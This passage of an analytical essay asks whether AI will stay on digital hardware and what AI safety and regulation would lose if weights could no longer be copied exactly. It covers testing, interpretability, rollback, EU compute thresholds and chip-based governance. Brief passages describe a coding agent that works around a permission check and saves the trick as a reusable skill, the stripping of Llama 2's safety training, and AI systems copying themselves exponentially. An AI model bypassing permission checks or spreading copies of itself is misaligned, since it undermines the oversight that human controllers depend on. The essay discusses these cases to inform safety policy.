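Japan's Fifth Generation project began in 1982 and aimed to build, within ten years, parallel computers that could draw logical conclusions from large collections of facts. It cost about 50 billion yen and produced working machines with hundreds of processors. By the time it ended, general-purpose processors had become much faster, and few people outside the project wanted computers specialised for logic.

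Both kinds of machine were digital, so their software outlived them. Symbolics later sold a program that let ordinary workstations run the Lisp machine's operating system, and the Japanese researchers released a compiler that translated their programs for standard computers. If either kind of machine had become dominant, AI would still have been easy to copy.

The analog neural chips of the late 1980s and early 1990s are a relevant precedent. Intel's ETANN, from 1989, stored about 10,000 weights as electric charge and did around two billion multiplications a second, far more than a personal computer could. Individual chips varied, so users often finished training with their own chip connected, which partly fitted the weights to that chip. Few people bought ETANN. Neural networks still had limited practical use, and digital processors kept improving.

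The steady improvement of general-purpose chips made them hard for any rival to beat. Suppose a team designs a specialized chip that performs eight times better than current general-purpose chips, but needs six years to bring it to market. If general-purpose chips double in performance every two years, they will match it by the time it is released.

Digital AI chips are improving at least as fast as ordinary processors did before their progress slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power a dollar buys grows by 49 per cent a year. At that rate, an analog chip that takes six years to develop will have to beat digital chips that offer about 11 times as much computing power per dollar as today's.

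Specialised hardware has succeeded once, when AI moved to graphics processors (GPUs) and then to chips designed for neural networks. This greatly changed what researchers could do, but a model's weights were still files that could run on other machines. Sales to video game players had already paid for GPU development, an advantage that unsuccessful specialised hardware lacked.

These cases can't show very much. One simple way to estimate a challenger's chances from a short record is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After three failures, it gives the next challenger a chance of

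(0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20 per cent.

However, only the analog chips were a real test of hardware that isn't digital, and after a single failure the rule gives 33 per cent. The three failures are also not independent, because they happened partly for the same reason. History is a reason to doubt any particular rival, but it is weak evidence that digital computing will always dominate.

### What the forecasts imply

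The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to superintelligence.

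The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated the speedup due to AI at 1.7-fold, or roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. They then used several methods to estimate what would follow.

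| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of an earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

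The agreement between these dates counts for less because several of the methods depend on the same report about one company. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote the update quickly and that it may contain modelling errors, although they doubt these would change the main conclusions. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November.

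The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved unevenly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The forecast moved by more than a year in one update, so it could move back in a later one.

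Others also expect powerful AI soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists an October interview in which Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis put AGI two to three years away. Some researchers still expect it to take decades. Abram Demski, a participant in the debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, admits that his median has been a few years or a few decades depending on whom he had talked to most recently.

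### How long a new kind of chip takes

New chip technologies have usually taken much longer than these forecasts allow. The dates below are approximate because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a first demonstration.

| Technology | Early laboratory demonstration | Mass production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-gate memory, which stores data as trapped charge | 1967 | 1971 | 4 |
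| Magnetic memory based on tunnel junctions | 1995 | 2006 | 11 |
| FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin | 1989 | 2011 | 22 |
| Printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Phase-change memory | 1968 | About 2008 | 40 |

All of these succeeded, so the table leaves out the many ideas that never reached a factory. But physics was only part of the reason for the long waits. Phase-change memory took 40 years partly because other kinds of memory were good enough, and a company that badly wanted it could have moved faster.

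Analog AI chips also store their weights in flash and phase-change cells that are already in mass production, so the remaining work is mostly on accuracy, circuits and software. A good analog chip for running trained models could quite plausibly arrive within five years. An analog machine that could train a leading model is much further away, because nobody has trained a model of that size on analog hardware.

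Once a new chip is ready, it could spread quickly. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, as Epoch AI reports for 8-bit operations, then more than 60 per cent of the total is less than a year old. A design that took over all new production would soon do most of the world's computing. Getting a chip ready is the slow part. If superintelligence arrives by 2030, a chip based on a new physical principle would have to be nearly ready now to be in wide use by then.

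### A new algorithm on old chips

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects the present approach to fail for a different reason. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will instead discover a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. He infers that a fairly simple and very general algorithm exists because people invented farming, science and rockets with the same basic brain design. He expects superintelligence to follow zero to two years after such an algorithm starts to do impressive work.

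AI could change greatly without a large change in hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC from that year could run an AI as able as John von Neumann at human speed. Byrnes assumes one digital operation for each signal at a synapse, which is at the low end of the range that people defend. Byrnes also estimates that a brain has learned no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on the PC's graphics card.

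Byrnes then argues that even these figures are too high, because engineers would not have to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them, which takes far longer. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it for a chip and leave out the biology. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, largely compensates for how slowly nerves carry signals, a problem that chips do not have.

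One weakness in this argument is that it infers that a general algorithm must be simple. Byrnes points out that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, but the genome holds about 750 megabytes (three billion letters at two bits each). If only 1 per cent of that described the brain's learning algorithm, the algorithm would still be a 7.5-megabyte program, which could take a long time to work out. Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools, like search engines. METR's estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research is evidence against that.

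Even if Byrnes is right, the separation of software from hardware would matter more than it does now, because a superintelligence that fitted on a gaming PC could run on millions of existing machines. Byrnes accepts that one material can be far better than another for the same algorithm, so the new algorithm might run slowly on GPUs, but it would be no harder to copy.

Demski's debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is also about algorithms. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many ideas that evolution found through a very rich search and that people mostly haven't found. Demski replies that AI companies have changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits, first by training chat models on human feedback in 2022, and then by rewarding correct reasoning in 2024. Demski adds that researchers can keep trying after each failure. Benson-Tilsen may be right that important ideas are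 missing, but both methods Demski cites ran on the same kinds of chip, and nothing in Benson-Tilsen's argument requires a new kind.

### Can AI speed up the hardware?

The historical delays might be misleading if AI can design chips much faster than people do. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose and test programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit. Google adopted the simpler circuit for a future AI chip.

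AI contributed much more to chip design in 2026. OpenAI reported in November that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. The same models helped AMD improve the design of its next flagship GPU by 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. This reportedly compressed a year of development into less than five months (Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*). Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the usual design cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year, and that Jalapeño's designers sent it to the factory after about nine months.

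Start-ups have gone further, though not yet as far as a finished chip:

- Architect Labs announced in August that two people had written the specification for an AI chip called Redwood, and that its AI had designed and checked the chip in less than two weeks. Redwood runs on an FPGA, the kind of reprogrammable chip that Thompson used.
- An AI agent designed a complete processor in 12 hours, according to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026). Its layout used an academic model of a manufacturing process, not a real factory's.
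- Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, describes Frostbite, a new kind of processor that did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core. On 15 tasks for which AI had not tuned it, the figure was 3.83. All of these tests took place before anyone had made the chip.

Frostbite is the most interesting of these because the agents changed the architecture rather than only refining an existing one. It is less clear how reliably agents can take a chip all the way from a description of its circuits to a layout ready for the factory. In July, *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still treated this as an open question for general coding agents.

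Faster design shortens only part of the delay. Suppose a digital chip takes 20 months to design, four to make the first samples, six to test and correct, and six to reach full production. If AI cuts the design time tenfold, to two months, the total falls only by half, from 36 months to 18.

Building computers that use a new physical principle requires even more physical work. Suppose engineers need 20 rounds of test chips to make a new kind of memory cell reliable, and each round takes three months. The rounds alone will take five years, even with no time spent thinking between them. A brilliant AI could plan better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. If that reduced the number of rounds to five, the job would take 15 months.

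This is the best argument that hardware could change sooner than history suggests. But an AI that could do this across a whole new technology would probably be close to superintelligence itself. Improving its own software would also usually be quicker than developing new hardware. So new hardware is more likely to arrive after the first superintelligence than before it.

AI may also be increasing digital computing's lead over analog for now. Its recent successes in chip design are nearly all with digital circuits, where software can quickly check whether a circuit gives the right answer. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) describes seven chip-design agents that Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, planned to make generally available by the end of 2026. If such tools improve digital chips every year, analog chips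 will have more to catch up with.

### What would a mature superintelligence keep?

Nobody has direct evidence about what a superintelligence would build once it could design and manufacture its own hardware. We can only reason about the trade-offs it would face, and it might know of options that nobody has thought of.

Saving energy would probably matter more to a superintelligence than to companies today, which spend far more on chips than on electricity. If automated factories made chips very cheaply, energy and cooling could become the main limits on how much thinking the superintelligence could do.

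Whether analog hardware was worth using would then depend on how long each machine kept the same skills. Suppose an analog machine uses 0.1 kilowatts where a digital one uses 1, and teaching it its skills takes 720 kilowatt-hours. It saves 0.9 kilowatts, so it needs

720 ÷ 0.9 = 800 hours,

or about 33 days, to make up for the energy used in teaching it. If its skills are out of date after a week, it wastes energy. If they last ten years, it saves more than a hundred times what the teaching cost.

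This suggests that exact copying would be most valuable while a superintelligence was still improving quickly, and that it might have more reason to give up copying once it had learned most of what it needed. But it could also etch its stable skills into digital circuits, as Taalas does, which would save energy and still allow identical copies. To justify giving up exact copying, analog hardware would therefore have to beat hardwired digital chips as well as programmable ones.

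A superintelligence would also have reason to stay digital because digital copies are easier to check against each other. Two copies can confirm that they match by comparing short fingerprints, perhaps 32 bytes long, each calculated from all of a copy's weights. If even one weight out of a trillion has changed, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ. Two analog machines are never exactly the same, so a superintelligence that used them would have to decide how much difference was harmless. Being able to check for an exact match could matter a lot to a system with parts on several continents or planets that wanted to be sure none of them had drifted towards other goals.

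A superintelligence might also want some of its parts to be impossible to copy, for instance to stop a rival from stealing them. But encryption could provide much of that protection for digital weights while still letting their owner make backups.

Living things are partly digital. A cell stores its hereditary information in DNA as a sequence written in four distinct letters, and its repair machinery limits copying errors to roughly one in a billion letters. Most of what the body does with that information is continuous chemistry. Evolution never produced a way to store a brain's learned skills digitally, but an engineer who could do so would have good reason to.

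A mature superintelligence would probably do something similar, storing its knowledge and goals digitally and using analog parts for jobs such as processing sensor data. Individual machines could be exceptions. For example, a probe on a century-long journey with a few watts of power might do best with an analog mind that learns from its own experience, even if nobody could ever recover everything it had learned.

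## What would AI safety and regulation lose without the separation?

An AI company can test one copy of a model, study its weights, and undo an update that made it worse. These practices rely on different properties of software-hardware separation, so a new kind of machine might end one and leave the others intact. Losing exact copying would also reduce some dangers, such as theft.

### Testing every copy at once

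Testing relies on exact copying. If a company tests one copy of a digital model on a million prompts, the results hold for every other copy, apart from the small rounding differences that batching causes. The company still doesn't know how the model will respond to prompts it hasn't tried.

If each device has learned for itself, the tested devices are only a sample. Suppose that a share p of all devices has a dangerous fault, and a company tests n devices chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the company can rule out any value of p that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. For 300 devices, the borderline is about 1 per cent:

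0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The shortcut is called the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies, as regulators require, apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials.

A company that sold a million robots after 300 perfect tests might therefore have sold 10,000 faulty ones. It would need three million perfect tests to bring the limit down to one in a million, so it would be easier to test every robot before selling it, much as governments test every driver. Even then, the results would go out of date as the robots kept learning.

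AI safety and regulation would lose much less with analog chips that load a shared set of noise-tolerant weights, because engineers could test the weights in simulation and then check a sample of real chips.

Differences between devices can also be an advantage. Suppose that any separately trained system has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden fault. A million copies of one system have a 1 per cent chance of all being faulty, whereas among a million separately trained devices, about 10,000 will almost certainly be faulty. The copies are much safer if one faulty machine could cause a catastrophe, but the separate devices are safer if it would take many machines failing together, such as most of the controllers in a power grid.

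Exact copying also makes experiments more precise. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, propose to measure how self-improvement affects safety by starting two systems from the same saved state, then letting one update itself while the other stays frozen. Researchers with devices that already differed would have to compare large groups instead. If the devices' safety scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two groups of 100 would have a standard error of

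5 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.7 points,

so they could easily miss an update that lowered safety by 1 point. Medical researchers manage with experiments of this kind, but they are slow and expensive.

### Looking inside

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a network produces its answers, relies on being able to read the network's internals. Researchers record the numbers inside a network as it runs, set some to zero or replace them with numbers from another run, and see how the answer changes.

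Some of this would still work on analog machines. Researchers could record the digital numbers that most in-memory chips produce between steps. They could also hold parts of a chip constant, as Thompson did, though his test showed which cells mattered and did not fully explain why. Living neurons would be harder to study because electrodes pick up only part of their activity.

A system that never stops learning creates a different problem. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) argues that neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain, will escape current audits because many of them change their own weights during use. It suggests publishing a weight-change ratio for these chips, which is the share of weights that changed in a given period. If 2,000 of a million weights changed in an hour, the ratio would be 0.2 per cent. A sudden jump would warn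 auditors that the system was learning something new or that someone had tampered with it, and the owner would not have to reveal the weights.

This would be a useful alarm but a poor substitute for inspection, because it counts changes without showing what they did. A few well-chosen changes can matter more than thousands of random ones. Auditors can still inspect a system that learns continuously. If the chip is digital, its owner can save all the weights every hour and give auditors the files.

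### Undoing a change

Restoring an earlier version of a model requires that its weights can be read and copied exactly. The company saves the weights before an update and, if something goes wrong, loads the old file onto every machine. Saving DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes every day for a year would take about 245 terabytes, or roughly a dozen large hard drives.

Even restoring a perfect backup may not undo all the harm. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent finds a workaround for a permission check and saves it as a reusable skill. A later model trains on the agent's work and learns the same workaround, so deleting the skill no longer removes the problem. Gong and colleagues recommend recording where each update came from, so that engineers can find and retest everything derived from it. They also point out that restoring a power grid's old control software can't reverse a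 blackout that is already spreading.

The owner of a mortal device cannot restore an earlier version of it, and can only train it further, replace it with one that lacks its experience, or switch it off. Correcting a fault in a million such devices would mean teaching each one the correction and checking that it had learned. Accident investigators would also lose evidence. After a crash, they can run an exact copy of a digital car's software on the recorded sensor data, but a mortal device driving the car might have been destroyed with it.

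### Counting operations

The EU AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Under the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common way to estimate the number is to allow six operations for each weight and token, two to run the network and four to work out the corrections. A network with 100 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

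6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the threshold.

The threshold relies on separate progress because it uses the amount of work the hardware does as a rough measure of what the software can do. It also works only if the operations can be counted. The Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers only operations "involving floating-point numbers". An analog chip multiplies with voltages and currents, so on a literal reading most of its work wouldn't count. Digital training that used only whole numbers wouldn't count either.

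The operation count for living neurons is too uncertain to be useful. A human brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first 20 years if each signal counts as one operation, or 6 × 10²⁵ if each counts as a thousand, so the total could fall above or below the threshold depending on how a regulator counts.

The Act does provide alternatives. Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the European Commission estimate training computation from its cost, duration and energy use. Energy use would be a misleading measure for analog machines. NVIDIA's newest systems need at least 400 megawatt-hours for 10²⁵ 8-bit operations, while an analog machine ten times as efficient would need 40 for equivalent work. To correct for this, regulators would have to know the machine's efficiency, which is hard to measure without counting operations.

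The Commission can also classify a model by testing what it can do, and it must update the threshold when changes in hardware or algorithms require it. Recital 111, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the number as an initial threshold that needs benchmarks alongside it. A new kind of computer would therefore weaken one presumption without making the whole law useless. The greater loss would be early warning, because developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts but can't test a system's abilities until it exists.

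### Why regulators watch chips

Regulators have focused on chips partly because software is so easy to copy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control once they spread, whereas chips are physical objects with four convenient features:

- Large groups of chips are easy to detect. Only about 140 data centres in 2023 were of the size class, above 100 megawatts, that probably trained GPT-4.
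- The owner of a chip can stop other people from using it.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- Few companies make them. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces.

The table applies these features to other machines.

| Feature | Analog machines that learn for themselves | Hardwired digital chips | Living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
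| Easy to detect | Weaker: they may need less power | Weaker when running a model, but training it still needs other chips | Mostly fails: cultures are small and use little power |
| Easy to deny to others | Holds | Holds | Mostly holds, though laboratories can grow more cells |
| Easy to count | Holds for machines, fails for operations | Holds | Holds for cultures, fails for operations |
| Made by few companies | Could fail: some designs need only older factories | Mostly holds: large models need advanced factories | Fails: many laboratories can grow neurons |

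The last feature may be the most fragile. Sastry and colleagues' figures are for chips made with the most advanced processes, labelled 7 nanometres or below. The start-up Mythic used a 40-nanometre process for its analog flash chips, and many more factories can use that process. If analog chips of that kind could train leading models, controlling a few suppliers would no longer be enough.

Sastry and colleagues write in a footnote that they expect neuromorphic chips to be useful mainly for running trained models and to keep relying on the silicon supply chain in the short term. They add that better hardware would not remove the need for computing power. This still seems right, but that need helps regulators only if they can find where the computing power comes from. More usefully, they recommend reviewing the thresholds and the list of controlled technologies at least once a year.

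Some proposals would put the controls inside the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying what they do or enforcing limits. One design is a meter that would give a chip an allowance that shrinks as it computes. It would use 10,000 small security blocks containing up to 400 million transistors in total, or 0.5 per cent of the number on an H100. According to an estimate Ansari cites, such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then.

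The survey does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware. A meter that counts operations would be of little use on an analog chip, but one that counts hours could work on almost any machine.

Kashif and colleagues propose that makers of chips for devices outside data centres publish the energy their chips use per answer on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. Energy per answer is a good measure of efficiency but a very poor guide to danger, since harmless devices such as pocket calculators also use little energy.

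Their main example has a similar weakness. IBM's NorthPole chips ran a language model with 3 billion weights about 73 times as efficiently as an H100, but the H100 handled one request at a time while 16 NorthPole cards handled 28 at once. NorthPole is also a digital chip that only runs trained models, so its efficiency could not help anyone stay below a training threshold.

Kashif and colleagues' best suggestion is to classify machines by how governable they are, for example by whether their weights stay fixed, keep changing or exist only as analog states. Regulators could then ask for more testing of machines that nobody can copy or inspect.

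### What would become safer

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can't rely only on rules about how people use AI, because copies of a model are easy to share and hard to find, and thieves can steal the weights. These problems depend largely on exact copying. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could download DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes in about an hour and a half. The owner would still have the original and might not notice the theft.

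Someone who stole a mortal machine would get only one, and its owner would probably notice it was missing. The thief could instead train an imitation on the machine's answers, but this would take longer, and the owner could limit how many questions anyone could ask.

Nobody could publish a mortal AI on the internet either. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop people from changing them. Sastry and colleagues describe how researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU. The owner of a mortal machine might be able to retrain it in the same way, but couldn't send the result to other people.

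A mortal AI, which can't be copied, would also multiply more slowly. Suppose a digital AI can copy itself to another machine in an hour, and every copy does the same. With enough machines available, there would be about 17 million (2²⁴) after a day. If a mortal AI needed a month to teach another machine, and each machine it taught went on to teach others at the same rate, there would be 4,096 (2¹²) after a year. People would have much more time to respond, though 4,096 capable AIs could still do a lot of harm.

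Encryption can give digital AI some of the same protection. It is weaker than making the model physically impossible to copy, because someone could steal the key or break into a chip. But the company could still test, inspect and restore the model, so encryption seems better in most cases.

### Does safety research assume too much?

MoSSAIC ("Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities") is a 2025 proposal that criticises safety research for depending too much on the systems that exist now. A "substrate" here is whatever a system needs to run, including its network design and hardware. MoSSAIC argues that mechanistic interpretability, the detailed study of a network's internal parts, relies on the risky assumptions that the structure of AI systems will stay similar enough for today's tools to keep working, and that knowing this structure will be enough to predict whether a system is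 safe.

The first bet can fail without any change in hardware. When transformers replaced earlier language networks, researchers needed new tools to study how information moved through them. An AI agent can also keep its plans in an outside file, where a tool that searches only the network will miss them.

General theories of intelligent agents avoid this dependence, but they leave out details that matter in practice. For example, quicksort and mergesort, two standard methods of sorting a list, need a similar number of steps in theory, yet one can be much faster on a real processor because it uses the memory better. MoSSAIC proposes that researchers describe an idea such as deception informally and have AI turn it into a precise definition for each new kind of system. It compares this to having AI write a personal email to every guest instead of filling in names on a template.

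The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, because nobody has shown that AI can translate safety ideas reliably in this way, and a subtle mistake in a definition of deception might be hard to notice. The first bet has also held up fairly well so far. Mamba, a new network design, appeared in December 2023, and within about three months researchers had adapted tools made for transformers to it. But Mamba ran on ordinary chips, and its weights could be read. A better translation of the theory won't help with a machine whose internal state can't be measured.

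Gong and colleagues treat hardware as one of five parts of a self-improving AI where safety problems can arise and spread. Suppose an AI repairs a circuit design, and the new version passes every test of its normal function but weakens a security check. If engineers reuse the circuit, later chips will have the same weakness. The concern is timely because AI already helps design commercial chips. But Gong and colleagues' remedies rely on saved versions and records of what came from what, so they suit changeable digital hardware much better than mortal machines.

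DeepMind's safety plan contains the obvious reply to both. Shah and colleagues say that nobody can develop an effective plan without a basic model of how people will build AI. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers could quickly add to current systems. They also admit that a new paradigm would make many of their plans inappropriate.

This reply is strong for the first superintelligence, which will probably run on digital chips, but weaker for later machines. Shah and colleagues hope that each generation of safe AI will help make the next one safe, and the generation doing that work might also choose new hardware. Developers could prepare for this now by requiring that any powerful successor keep a complete digital copy of its weights. Mixed analog-digital chips could meet that requirement too.
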